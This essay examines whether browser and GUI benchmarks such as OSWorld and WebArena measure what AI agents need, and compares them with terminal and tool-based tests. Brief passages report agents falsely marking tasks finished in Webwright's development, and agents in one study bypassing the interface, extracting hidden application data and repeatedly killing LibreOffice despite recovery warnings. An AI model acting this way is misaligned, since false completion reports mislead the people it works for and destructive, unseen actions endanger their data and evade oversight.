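# Do benchmarks built on browsers and graphical interfaces measure the abilities AI agents will need?

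## How AI agents operate software and how they are tested

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, observing an environment and acting on it until it finishes a task or gives up. Much of the work people would like to give agents is done in software, so researchers have built tests, or benchmarks, in which an agent must do things like find an old order on a shopping site or repair a table in an office program. Many of these benchmarks require the agent to use software as a person would, by reading a screen and working a mouse and keyboard.

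Critics think testing agents through graphical interfaces gives a poor picture of what they can do. Software also accepts commands and code, and a model that struggles with a menu might do the same job in a few lines of Python. Defenders reply that plenty of software can only practically be used through its screen, and that coping with an unfamiliar screen is an ability worth measuring. Other researchers would let the agent choose between the screen and code. The disagreement affects how to interpret results on OSWorld, a widely used desktop benchmark, where the top score rose from about 12% in 2024 to about 90% in the summer of 2026.

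### What an agent sees and does

A human interface is any way of operating software that its makers designed for people. It is usually a web page or a graphical user interface (GUI), which has windows, menus and buttons that a person operates with a mouse and keyboard. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two agents on GUI tasks. One of them, Agent S2, relies on a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. The harness first takes a screenshot. A large language model reads the screenshot and the task history, then writes a plan for the next action. A smaller vision model turns the plan into screen coordinates, and the harness clicks or types there. The large model then looks at a new screenshot to judge whether the action had the intended effect. On one task, creating a user account with access to a single folder,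 Agent S2 went through this cycle 50 times and took more than 40 minutes.

Grounding means finding the right place on the screen for an intended action. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent observed and did during a task.

Agents can perceive software in several ways. Screenshots work for any program that a person could use. For web pages, an agent can also read the page source, the HTML text from which a browser draws the page. The accessibility tree is a structured list of the elements on a screen, with the role, name and state of each (for example, a button named "Save" that is greyed out). Screen readers for blind users rely on it, and it spares the agent most of the work of interpreting an image. But Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OSWorld* that some programs support it badly and that a single screen can take up tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments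 in which language models process text. Some harnesses instead draw numbered labels on the screenshot, so that the model can choose a number rather than guess a coordinate.

Acting on software divides along similar lines. An agent at a human interface moves the mouse, clicks, scrolls and types. A programmatic interface is any way of operating software by structured text or code, and it comes in several forms:

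- An API (application programming interface) is a documented set of requests that one program can send to another.
- A command line, or CLI, is a text terminal in which typed commands run programs and change files.
- MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format in which software offers its functions to AI models as callable tools.
- A skill layer is a prepared set of commands that exposes an application's functions to an agent.

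One of the benchmarks below includes a shopper's question, "When did I last buy shampoo?" An agent using the human interface opens the account page, clicks through the order history and reads each order. If the shop has an API, the agent can instead request the list of orders and search the returned text.

A screen-only agent sees screenshots and acts only by mouse and keyboard. A mixed agent may use both the GUI and programmatic interfaces within one task. The two categories overlap, because a screen-only agent can also type code into a terminal window.

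### The parts of a benchmark

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks with a way of scoring them. The documentation of OSWorld walks through a task about saving a web page, which shows the five parts that such a test needs:

- The instruction tells the agent what to achieve. Here a user wants the open web page as a PDF on the desktop, with the default filename and no margins.
- The starting state is the condition of the computer when the agent begins. A setup script launches the Chrome browser and opens a particular blog post.
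- The observations are what the agent gets to see, in this case a screenshot, the accessibility tree, or both.
- The action space is the set of actions the benchmark allows. OSWorld's consists of mouse and keyboard commands plus three special ones, with which the agent waits, declares the task finished or declares it impossible.
- The verifier is the program or judge that decides whether the agent did the task. This one makes its own PDF from the same web address and compares it with the file on the desktop.

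The task file fixes the instruction, the starting state and the verifier. What the agent observes and the actions available to it also depend on the harness, so two teams running the same task can give their agents rather different means of doing it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. Suppose an agent knows which chart a report needs but misses the chart button by ten pixels and scores zero. That score is correct as a measure of screen operation but misleading as a measure of skill at office work. The same test can therefore have good construct validity for one ability and poor validity for another, and much of the dispute over human interfaces depends on which ability people have in mind.

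### WebArena and OSWorld

This style of testing goes back to World of Bits, which Tianlin Shi and colleagues published in 2017. Many of its tasks used tiny made-up web pages, where a program had to click a named button or pick a date from a calendar. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists World of Bits among the environments that oversimplify real websites, but follows it in having agents act through the equivalents of keyboard and mouse.

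WebArena replaces the toy pages with working websites that researchers host on their own machines. Zhou and colleagues reviewed about 200 examples from their own browser histories and chose four common types of site: an online shop, a Reddit-style discussion forum, a code-hosting platform (GitLab), and the back office of an online store. They filled the sites with data sampled from real ones and added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and a copy of Wikipedia. The sites are self-hosted because live websites change without notice and block automated visitors, which would make scores from different months hard to compare.

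Zhou and colleagues generated the benchmark's 812 tasks from 241 templates. In one task, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, work out an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file in a GitLab repository. The agent can receive each page as a screenshot, as page source or as an accessibility tree. It can click at a coordinate or on an element it identifies by number, and identifying elements by number removes most of the grounding problem.

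Zhou and colleagues describe the environment by a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a set of observations *O* and a transition function *T*, which gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action. A reward function, *r*(*a*₁…*a*ₙ, *s*₁…*s*ₙ), measures success from the whole sequence of actions and states. The verifier either compares a short answer with a reference, sometimes using GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same thing, or inspects web pages and the sites' databases to check, for example, whether the order exists. At release, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%.

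OSWorld widened the setting from the browser to the whole computer. Xie and colleagues wrote 369 tasks for a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the harness can reset after every attempt. It runs Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office programs, the image editor GIMP, an email client, a media player and a code editor. The tasks come from forums, tutorials and other benchmarks, and about a quarter involve several programs. Thirty are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes those by recognising that they can't be done. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours writing and checking everything, much of that time on the 134 evaluation functions. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) later adapted the design for Windows.

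Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to start because of network problems. XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong research group that runs the benchmark, says on its official *OSWorld* page that testers may drop them, so most scores are based on 361 tasks.

For a human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the programs before. The students solved 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, compared with 35 seconds on a sample of WebArena tasks. The best model, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, solved 12.24%, and the best result using only the screen was 5.80%. Much of the difficulty was in grounding, which means matching an intended action to the right place on the screen. The longer version of *OSWorld* (2024) analyzes 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts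 images. More than 75% of these attempts contained inaccurate clicks, often after a detailed and correct plan.

Success also fell with the length of the task. GPT-4V solved about 17% of the tasks that took people under a minute and under 5% of those that took more than three minutes. Researchers often summarize this relation with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. OSWorld's tasks are short by this measure, but its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2*.

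In July 2025 XLANG Lab released a repaired edition of OSWorld. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says that about ten people spent two months working on some 300 reported problems, including changed websites, vague instructions and verifiers that rejected valid solutions. The lab also began running submitted agents itself. The later rows below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the lab's official results as of 7 August 2026.

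| Date | Who or what | Means | Step limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Students | Screen, mouse and keyboard | none stated | 72.4% |
| 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision | Screenshots | 15 | 5.8% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Accessibility tree | 15 | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshots | 50 | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Screenshots and code | 150 | 60.8% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Screenshots and code | 100 | 90.2% |
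| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Screenshots | 100 | 86.0% |

Better models explain only part of the rise. The 2024 agents could take 15 steps per task, while the leaders of 2026 could take 100. With the model held fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The repair also changed the tasks. The students' 72% is an unreliable threshold because they worked on the unrepaired tasks and were seeing the programs for the first time. Most leaderboard entries come from a single run, so gaps of a point or two between neighbours mean little.

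The harness also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% on the official board. Steel.dev, which collects developers' own figures, lists 78.5% for the same model with the same 100-step limit but a harness that Anthropic had revised. Chance or later edits to the tasks may explain some of the six-point difference.

### One task by mouse and by script

An office task from OSWorld shows that the method an agent uses can have little effect on the result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discusses the task in a review of the benchmark. The agent starts with a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc and is instructed to fill each empty cell in the range B1:E30 with the value directly above it. Stating the range helps, because XLANG Lab found that "Fill all blank cells" alone left agents unsure whether to fill every empty cell or only some.

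Say cell B3 contains "North" and the three cells beneath it are empty. By mouse and keyboard, the work could go like this:

1. The agent receives a screenshot, reads the grid and works out that the gap runs from B4 to B6.
2. It clicks on B3.
3. It holds down Shift and clicks on B6, which selects the four cells from B3 to B6.
4. It presses Ctrl+D, the shortcut for Calc's Fill Down command. As LibreOffice's *Fill Cells* explains, this copies the top cell of a selection into the cells below it.
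5. It checks a new screenshot, looks for the next gap and repeats the procedure until columns B to E are full down to row 30.
6. It saves the file with Ctrl+S.

Each gap takes three actions, so ten gaps take thirty. That is twice as many as the 2024 agents were allowed for a whole task if they sent one command per step. Every click could also land on the wrong cell. In the 2024 experiments, Claude 3 mistook column B in Calc for column C, an error that would ruin this task however well the model understood it.

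Experienced users have a quicker method, which relies on the paste option "skip empty cells". A LibreOffice forum thread, *Does Calc has such special option as there is in Excel*, and a tutorial, *How to Fill Empty Cells with Value from Above or Below* (2023), both point to this option. The user first fills an unused block of the sheet with formulas that each repeat the cell above, then copies the original table and pastes it over that block with the option turned on. Existing values replace the formulas, but where the table has gaps, the formulas remain and show the value from above. Finally, the user pastes the result back as plain values and deletes the spare block. This takes about the same number of actions for two gaps as for fifty, but the agent has to know that the option exists and find it in a dialog box.

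The other route barely touches the grid. The agent reads the name of the file in the title bar, finds the file on the disk and runs a short script, here with an invented filename:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

path = "/home/user/table.xlsx"
book = load_workbook(path)
sheet = book.active

for row in sheet["B1:E30"]:
    for cell in row:
        if cell.value is None and cell.row > 1:
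            above = sheet.cell(cell.row - 1, cell.column)
            cell.value = above.value

book.save(path)
```

The script uses openpyxl, a Python package for editing spreadsheets. It goes through the range from top to bottom and gives each blank cell the value of the cell above it. This order also fills consecutive blanks correctly. If B4, B5 and B6 are blank, B4 takes its value from B3, then B5 from B4, then B6 from B5. Extra gaps take the agent no extra effort, and there is nothing to misclick. A mixed agent can run such a script directly. A screen-only agent can press Ctrl+Alt+T, which opens a terminal on Ubuntu, and type the script in. Tasks that can be done this way are common in OSWorld. Epoch AI estimates that almost half of the benchmark's tasks need little or no use of the GUI.

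The verifier treats both routes alike. The longer version of *OSWorld* explains that, for office tasks, it mainly fetches the finished file and either compares it with a reference copy or checks particular properties. It does not check the clicks or commands that produced the file, so an agent is not penalized for taking a route the task's designers did not anticipate.

The procedure still includes one step that uses the GUI. The task files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and models, include a similar Calc task in which the harness brings the spreadsheet window to the front and presses Ctrl+S just before the check. This helps an agent that made its changes by mouse and forgot to save. But if an agent changed the file by script while Calc still had the old version open, the save might overwrite the agent's changes. The agent could avoid this by reloading the file in Calc before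 it declares the task finished.

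## The case against testing on human interfaces, and the benchmarks that drop them

The objection to testing agents on human interfaces combines three independent claims. The first is that software will offer agents their own interfaces, so skill at clicking will hardly matter. The second is that GUI tests understate what a model can do, because they score a missed click the same as a failure to plan. The third is that screenshots and clicks take steps, time and tokens that no sensible business would spend.

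Most people who argue this way are writing about how to build agents, so applying their conclusion to benchmarks requires further argument. Someone could think that clicking through interfaces is a silly way for agents to work and still want to know how well they do it.

### Irrelevance: agents will get their own interfaces

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, call the usual approaches to web agents "ultimately misguided" because they have agents use the web as people do. They also criticize APIs, which companies write for human developers and which offer far fewer actions than web pages do. If a shop's API can't sort a list of products, for example, the agent has to use the web page instead.

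Lù and colleagues want websites to add an "Agentic Web Interface", designed for agents from the start. It would describe the state of a page without the clutter that only a browser needs, and keep track of that state. An agent that had requested all the shoes in a certain size could then ask for the same list sorted by price. An MCP server keeps no record of the earlier request, so it would have to send the list again. A site could also make agents queue at busy times, or require the user's consent before an agent deletes an account. Lù and colleagues argue for what the web ought to have, and deliberately offer no prototype. *Building the Web for Agents*, published later the same year (2025), presents a working framework, VOIX, and describes a web on which agents no longer need to reverse engineer pages made for people.

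The software developer jamiedubs (2025) makes a blunter version of the argument in *Computers controlling web browsers*, a blog post written the day after Amazon launched a tool for controlling browsers with a language model. The post predicts that site owners who want agents to visit will provide APIs or helpful labels. Those who don't already use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep automated visitors out. jamiedubs writes, "Web browsers are kind of bloated and meant for humans". On this view, clicking is a stopgap for sites that have no API but don't block bots. The argument would be strong if there were few such sites, but the post doesn't estimate how many there are, and much of the office software in the desktop benchmarks isn't a website.

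*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone agents, finds a "sampling bias" in GUI benchmarks, whose designers choose only tasks that a person could reasonably do by tapping. The benchmarks leave out questions like "did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?" or "which apps have been granted location permission". An agent with access to the phone's command line can answer both by looking up stored data.

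### Confounding: a missed click looks like a bad plan

Lù and colleagues write that human interfaces obscure the "potential capabilities" of web agents. Gu and colleagues describe the performance of GUI agents as "bounded by grounding accuracy". Some failures in tests of 2025 models are therefore weak evidence about the models' planning or arithmetic. In *ProBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 failed every Airbnb task because it couldn't hit the search box on the homepage. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to calculate the factorial of 7 because it couldn't press the 7 on a calculator.

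Small errors also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*ⁿ. If an agent always plans correctly but misplaces one click in fifty (*p* = 0.98), it completes a 15-step task about 74% of the time and a 30-step task about 55% of the time. Anyone who saw only the second score would conclude that the agent couldn't do nearly half of the tasks, even though it planned all of them correctly.

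| Reliability per step | 15 steps | 30 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 74% | 55% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 86% | 74% | 8% |
| 99.7% | 96% | 91% | 47% |

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single miss ruins the task. Neither assumption holds exactly. Claude missed the Airbnb search box repeatedly, and when misses are concentrated in fewer tasks like this, more tasks succeed than the formula predicts for the same overall miss rate. An agent that sees a new screenshot after each action can also notice a miss and click again. If it repairs nine misses in ten, its effective reliability per step rises from 98% to 99.8%, and it completes the 30-step task about 94% of the time.

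Long tasks provide a rough check on both assumptions. According to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, agents average more than 250 steps per task, and the best entry, Claude Opus 5, fully completes 44.3% of the tasks. If it got each step right 98% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete fewer than 1%. Matching its actual score without recovery would require about 99.7% reliability per step. The comparison is inexact because task lengths vary widely and many entries use a tool that sends actions in batches. Still, today's best agents must either make very few mistakes or recover well from them. They still do worse on longer tasks, and hardly any finish the longest workflows. Snorkel AI attributes part of this to agents losing track of things that are no longer on the screen, so that they repeat earlier work or follow outdated plans.

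Researchers can also separate the two kinds of failure directly. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a failure as a grounding error only if the agent's written reasoning named the correct target but its action missed it. *PointerBench* (2026) removes planning by specifying the action and testing only whether the model can find the right spot.

Even tests of clicking can misjudge clicks, because they normally mark a click correct only if it lands inside a box drawn around the target. A click outside the box may do the same thing, as when a user clicks the label next to a checkbox. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) reports that these harmless misses make up a larger share of errors for the strongest models than for weaker ones. Its survey of 29 recent papers found that new models typically differed from the best earlier model of their size by little more than a point, and it concludes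 that asking how many clicks miss is no longer useful. The confounding claim was probably a serious objection to the OSWorld scores of 2024, when most of the failures analyzed included inaccurate clicks, but it is a much weaker objection to the scores of late 2026.

### Waste: steps and tokens

Gu and colleagues illustrate the waste claim with a phone agent that has to delete a video from the Movies folder. Using the screen takes seven steps, through the Files app, a menu, the folder, a search and a confirmation. The command line takes three: list the files, delete the right one, and list them again to check. *CUA-Universe* (2026) observes that GUI agents tend to work through a batch one element at a time, so the gap grows when a task involves many items.

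Text also suits a language model better than pictures do. A terminal returns results, error messages and logs as text, and the survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) says this narrows the gap between the model and the system it controls.

Lù and colleagues estimate that one 20-step web task could cost about $40. They assume that the agent reads the full structure of the page at every step, and that each reading takes a million tokens and costs $2. This is close to a worst case, and it applies to agents that read page code. In the same paper, they describe screenshots as using few tokens, although screenshots leave out anything hidden in a closed menu.

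An inefficient method lowers an agent's benchmark score only if the agent runs out of steps or time. A slow method fails under a 15-step limit, like the one in the original OSWorld experiments. With a 500-step limit, the agent may still pass, but the run costs more. A company choosing an agent would want to see both the score and the cost.

### Webwright: writing scripts instead of clicking

At Microsoft Research, Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Webwright*, put the confounding and waste claims to work. They gave a web agent a terminal and let it control the browser by writing code. Their harness has only about 1,000 lines and runs a simple loop:

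1. The harness sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with its reasoning and a terminal command. To use a website, it writes a script with Playwright, a library for controlling browsers by code.
3. The harness runs the command and returns the output, including any error messages and any screenshots the script took.
4. The model corrects the script or writes the next one, until the task is done.

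To pick a date, for example, a clicking agent might press an arrow on a pop-up calendar, look at the new month, press again and then search for the day. An agent that writes scripts can do all this in one step, with a script that finds the calendar in the page's underlying structure, loops until the right month appears and selects the day. It can reuse the script for other dates. It can also open a fresh browser whenever it likes, because its progress is stored in its scripts and logs rather than in one browser window.

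During development, the model often marked tasks as finished when they weren't, so the harness now makes it run a final script in an empty folder and pass its own check before stopping. Long sessions also overflowed the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the harness condenses the record into a summary every 20 steps.

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and an AI judge scores the results. Webwright with GPT-5.4 reached 86.7% on it, at an average cost of $2.37 per task. Odysseys has 200 much longer tasks that span several sites. Webwright with GPT-5.4 reached 60.1% on these, compared with 33.5% for the same model when it worked by clicking.

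A follow-up by some of the same researchers puts the clicking score on Online-Mind2Web at 83.4%, which would make Webwright's gain there about three points, compared with 27 points on the long tasks. One would expect this difference if small errors add up over many steps, but Webwright also added the final check and the summaries, so clicking can't account for the whole gap. Webwright still works on pages made for people. It reads their structure, including the labels that site owners add for screen readers, and needs no special interface for agents. Its results therefore give little support to the irrelevance claim. Lu, Xu and colleagues concede that clicking, typing and scrolling are more general than code, since they work anywhere a person can work.

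The follow-up, *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to the desktop. The agent acts only through terminal commands, some of which can move the mouse when nothing else works. The harness takes a screenshot only when the agent requests one. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 67.9% of the available credit on 105 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks at $4.40 per task, compared with 62.7% at $13.90 in the official results. Part of the saving came from a price cut. At the old price, the new harness would have cost $5.70 per task.

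When agents click far less, other weaknesses become more prominent. GPT-5.5 most often failed by misreading the task, while GPT-5.6 Sol most often produced work that looked right but wasn't precise enough. Lu, Lee and colleagues also warn that direct access to files and settings lets an agent do damage that is hard to undo, and they leave safeguards such as automatic rollback to future work.

### Benchmarks without a graphical interface

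Other researchers have left the GUI out of the test. An early example is AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld's nine simulated apps, which include Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo and hold the data of about 100 invented users. The agent operates them by writing code that calls 457 different APIs. To settle a shared dinner bill, for instance, it might look up the amount in Gmail, find the friends in the phone's contacts and request the money through Venmo. The 750 tasks take an average of 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code. More than half belong to a "challenge" set with apps and APIs that don't appear in the training tasks, so the agent has to handle unfamiliar functions, much as a GUI agent handles unfamiliar screens.

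Terminal-Bench tests how well agents work at the command line. Terminal-Bench (2025), published with the first version, argued that terminals suit current agents because language models perform best with text. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one way to do it. In one task, configure-git-webserver, the agent must set up a web server that works with Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code.

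Agents have improved so fast that Terminal-Bench's developers keep replacing the tasks. In June 2025 the leading agent solved 52% of the first set. By October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.6% on version 2.1, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Version 3.0 replaced the tasks with 74 harder ones, and the best agent solved 34.4% of them at launch, according to Terminal-Bench. These tasks go well beyond programming and include producing engineering drawings, music scores and business decisions. Version 4.0 cut the set to 66 tasks and allowed eight hours for each. Snorkel AI lists a top score of 71.2% on version 4.1, for an agent called Copilot Fusion. The versions differ too much for these figures to form a single trend.

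Terminal tests have confounds too. In the query-optimize task, the instructions specified one database language, PostgreSQL, but the tests required another, Spark SQL, so an agent could fail by following the instructions. After Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed this and other faults in version 2.1, there was no longer any task that every agent failed.

Most terminal benchmarks still favour the technical work that people have always done in a terminal. *TUA-Bench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests everyday computing in the terminal. Its 120 tasks cover document editing, email and web research, as well as scientific and engineering work designed with specialists. A program checks the result of each task. The best agent at release, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, scored 65.8%.

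One of the tasks is to resize a chart in a spreadsheet file. A person would drag a corner, but the agent has to find and change the chart's dimensions by command. Vaughan (2026), in *TUA-Bench and the General-Purpose Terminal Agent*, reports that every combination of model and harness failed at chart resizing, slide layout and some work with spreadsheet formulas. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.4% with one general-purpose harness and 59.7% with another, so dropping the GUI still doesn't separate the model's ability from the effect of the harness.

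MCP-Atlas, from Scale Labs, tests only the use of MCP tools. It has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers. For each task, the agent gets 10 to 25 tools, including the ones it needs and some plausible distractors. One task asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about controls on online advertising. It also asks when and where the user's most engaging ad campaign ran, among those that started between 2015 and 2023. The agent has to search a library of papers and then query the user's advertising database. Three campaigns tie for first, and the reference answer includes all three. GPT-5 found them, while GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the wrong place.

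An AI judge compares each answer with a list of expected facts, and an answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit. Muse Spark 1.1 has the top score, 88.1%. Part of the rise in scores since the benchmark's release comes from a new judge and a higher limit on tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 62.3% to 69.8% after those changes.

The failures on MCP-Atlas weaken the idea that a programmatic interface gives a clear view of a model's planning. Scale Labs attributes roughly half to two thirds of them to errors in using tools. The most common error is calling no tool. In another, the model picks the right tool but enters a value incorrectly, such as a date in the wrong format. That error is much like a missed click, because the agent knew what to do but got the interface wrong.

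### The reply: somebody prepared the tools

Defenders of GUI testing reply that these benchmarks depend on tools somebody prepared. Developers wrote AppWorld's 457 APIs by hand, and MCP-Atlas gives the agent a list that always includes the tools the task requires. A high score shows that an agent can use good tools when it has them. If an employee's expense system has no such tools, the score is little guide to whether the agent could file a claim.

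The quality of the tools also affects the result. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) gave agents the same tasks through both kinds of interface and found that success by command line depended on whether the skill layer offered reliable commands for what each task required. Repairing those commands recovered much of the performance that command-line agents had lost. A low score can therefore result from a missing command on the command line or a missed click in a GUI.

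Designers of both graphical and terminal benchmarks also tend to choose tasks that suit their interface. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) based the 1,530 tasks in *TerminalWorld* on the way developers really use terminals, and found only a weak correlation (0.20) between scores on it and on Terminal-Bench.

Some work still needs the screen, even when an agent has good reason to avoid it. CUAWright's agent could do everything by command, yet with GPT-5.6 Sol it used mouse or keyboard input in 75 of the 105 desktop tasks, though sometimes only to bring a window to the front. Gu and colleagues, who favour the command line, looked for a command-line solution to every task in two phone benchmarks. They found none for 13 of 116 tasks in one and 16 of 117 in the other. These included drawing freehand, taking a photo and copying the details from a picture of a receipt. A few needed information that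 appears on the screen but that no public API provides, such as the total in a shopping cart.

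## The case for testing on human interfaces, and the benchmarks that keep them

Gu and colleagues found no command-line route for about one in eight of the phone tasks they checked. Phones are a favourable place to look for such routes because most Android apps share a few standard frameworks, which makes their inner structure fairly regular. The case for testing on human interfaces starts with desktop software, which is less regular. People wrote most programs for other people to use, so the screen is the part that had to work. An agent that can use a screen can at least attempt any task a person can.

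Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026. They point out that most applications have a graphical interface, while other descriptions of a program's state vary in quality. The Windows accessibility tree, for example, is often incomplete because applications use many different toolkits. This evidence is directly about accessibility data and bears only indirectly on how much software lacks a usable API.

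Sager and colleagues also distrust ready-made actions, such as "send email" or "create event", that each replace a series of clicks. Somebody usually has to write these by hand, and in their survey the researchers treat most such actions as shortcuts that may raise scores on narrow benchmarks without helping anyone build a general agent. They make an exception for actions that are useful almost everywhere, like opening an application. Their complaint would also apply to AppWorld's handwritten APIs.

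AI companies still put a lot of work into models that use graphical interfaces. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called computer use "a particularly important part of what's new" in GPT-6 Astra and described the model working through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. Brockman was launching a product, so this is weak evidence about where software is heading, but it does suggest that OpenAI's customers have many forms to fill in today.

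### Comparing agents with people

An agent's results are easier to compare with a person's when both do the same task on the same screen, which is why OSWorld's human baseline of 72% is meaningful. AppWorld tasks are done through API calls, so a baseline from office workers would mostly reflect their inexperience with APIs.

Agents and people can also be compared on time. OpenAI estimates in its September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 and earns 72.6% of the available credit. A skilled person's median time on the full benchmark is about 1.6 hours. So the agent is probably faster than a person, but it often leaves the task unfinished.

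Comparing agents with people can also show where agents are oddly weak. XLANG Lab and its partner Snorkel AI compared how long each OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person with the average credit that five models earned on it. Of the tasks that took people more than two hours, 76% were hard for the models, meaning that they earned less than 30% of the credit on average. But of the tasks that people finished in under half an hour, 44% were also hard for the models and only 11% were easy. A person can easily close a moving pop-up, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots may click where the pop-up used to be.

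The pop-up also shows a limit of the comparison. People watch a screen continuously, but the agents in these experiments saw still images, and the harness paused for three seconds after every action. The agents used the same software as a person but had a much poorer view of it, so the harness accounts for some of the gap.

### Following what an agent does

Defenders also argue that people can follow an agent's actions more easily when they are visible on screen. An accountant who knows the company's expense form can watch an agent fill it in and notice a wrong amount. If the agent instead runs a script that changes data stored in the browser, the accountant needs to know programming to understand what it did.

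XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI examined 216 trajectories by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of them and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. When one agent met an unexpected prompt, it repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents. The researchers treat this behaviour as a safety risk, especially when the agent could have paused and asked for help.

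Gu and Lù, who want agents to stop imitating people, would consider some of those bypasses common sense. The counts also don't show whether visible actions make supervision better. A terminal session leaves a text log that another program can search, whereas a person reviewing 300 screenshots will probably start skimming. The argument for visible actions seems most convincing when someone is watching live or approving a last step, such as submitting a claim.

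### Yu Su's hidden program

*Computer Use* (Su, 2025) gives a more ambitious reason to care about screens. Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, begins with Moravec's paradox, the observation that checkers is easy for machines and perception is hard. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while agents completed about 30–60% of the mostly simple tasks in benchmarks like OSWorld. Su thinks this is because of what a screen leaves out, and describes a GUI as a "lossy rendering of a hidden program".

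The hidden program includes the site's vocabulary, its business rules, the conditions each action requires and the effects it has. The page displays only some of this. One shop makes customers log in before they enter an address, while another takes payment first and creates the account afterwards. Some sites check a postal code early and others only at the end. GitHub's issues are called tickets in Jira and cards in Trello. On this view, an agent that only reacts to what is on the screen will keep getting stuck, because it also has to work out the rules that the page doesn't show.

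The Submit button on an expense form might be grey, with nothing on the page to explain why. Perhaps a receipt is missing, or the amount is above the limit that requires a manager's approval. The agent has to think of possible rules, try something that would distinguish between them, and remember the answer for the next claim. This is a good test of inference, and it depends little on how accurately the agent clicks.

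But Su's definition of computer use, given in a footnote, includes APIs, command lines and file systems as well as GUIs, and its core idea is "competent action in the digital world, not a particular interaction style". So the argument is hard to use as a defence of testing on screens alone. Rules can be just as hard to discover through an API. The same expense system might reject a request with a short error code, and the agent would have to guess the approval limit. Su's most extreme example of unwritten know-how is Amazon's cloud console, where professionals typically need months of training to combine hundreds of services. An agent using a command line would still need to know which services to combine.

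Su's argument supports screen-only tests only if screens hide more than other interfaces do, or hide it in a more instructive way. Sometimes they do, as when a page shows ten orders at a time while an API returns the full list with every field named. But screens can also reveal more, because designers add labels, warnings and greyed-out buttons to help newcomers guess the rules. The argument therefore supports testing agents on unfamiliar software with unstated rules, and gives little reason to prefer one interface over another.

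Su expects much of the value of these agents to come from chores that people never get round to, such as claiming small refunds or appealing against an insurer's decision. This favours testing on screens, because people usually do these chores through a company's website, and an insurer has no obvious reason to offer an API for appeals.

### The recommendation to use pixels, mouse and keyboard

Sager and colleagues go further than Su, recommending that general-purpose agents observe the screen as an image and act by mouse, touch and keyboard. Page code and accessibility data can carry useful information, such as a form field named "email-sender", but developers don't have to supply it. An agent that learns to rely on such names may fail on a site where the field has no name or a misleading one. Visual conventions are more consistent, and search boxes, for example, tend to look similar across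 sites. Screen coordinates are then a natural way to specify actions, because the agent already works from images.

The survey supports this with results from web benchmarks. MiniWoB++, a successor to World of Bits, uses artificial pages with clean, uniform code. Removing the text input from one agent that also received images cut its performance there by 75%. On Mind2Web, which uses realistic websites, text-based agents succeeded less than 10% of the time, while agents that used GPT-4V and screenshots reached up to 38%. The agents also had different underlying models, so this comparison can't show how much the images contributed. On OSWorld in 2024, by contrast, GPT-4 with the accessibility tree did about twice as well as the best screenshot agent.

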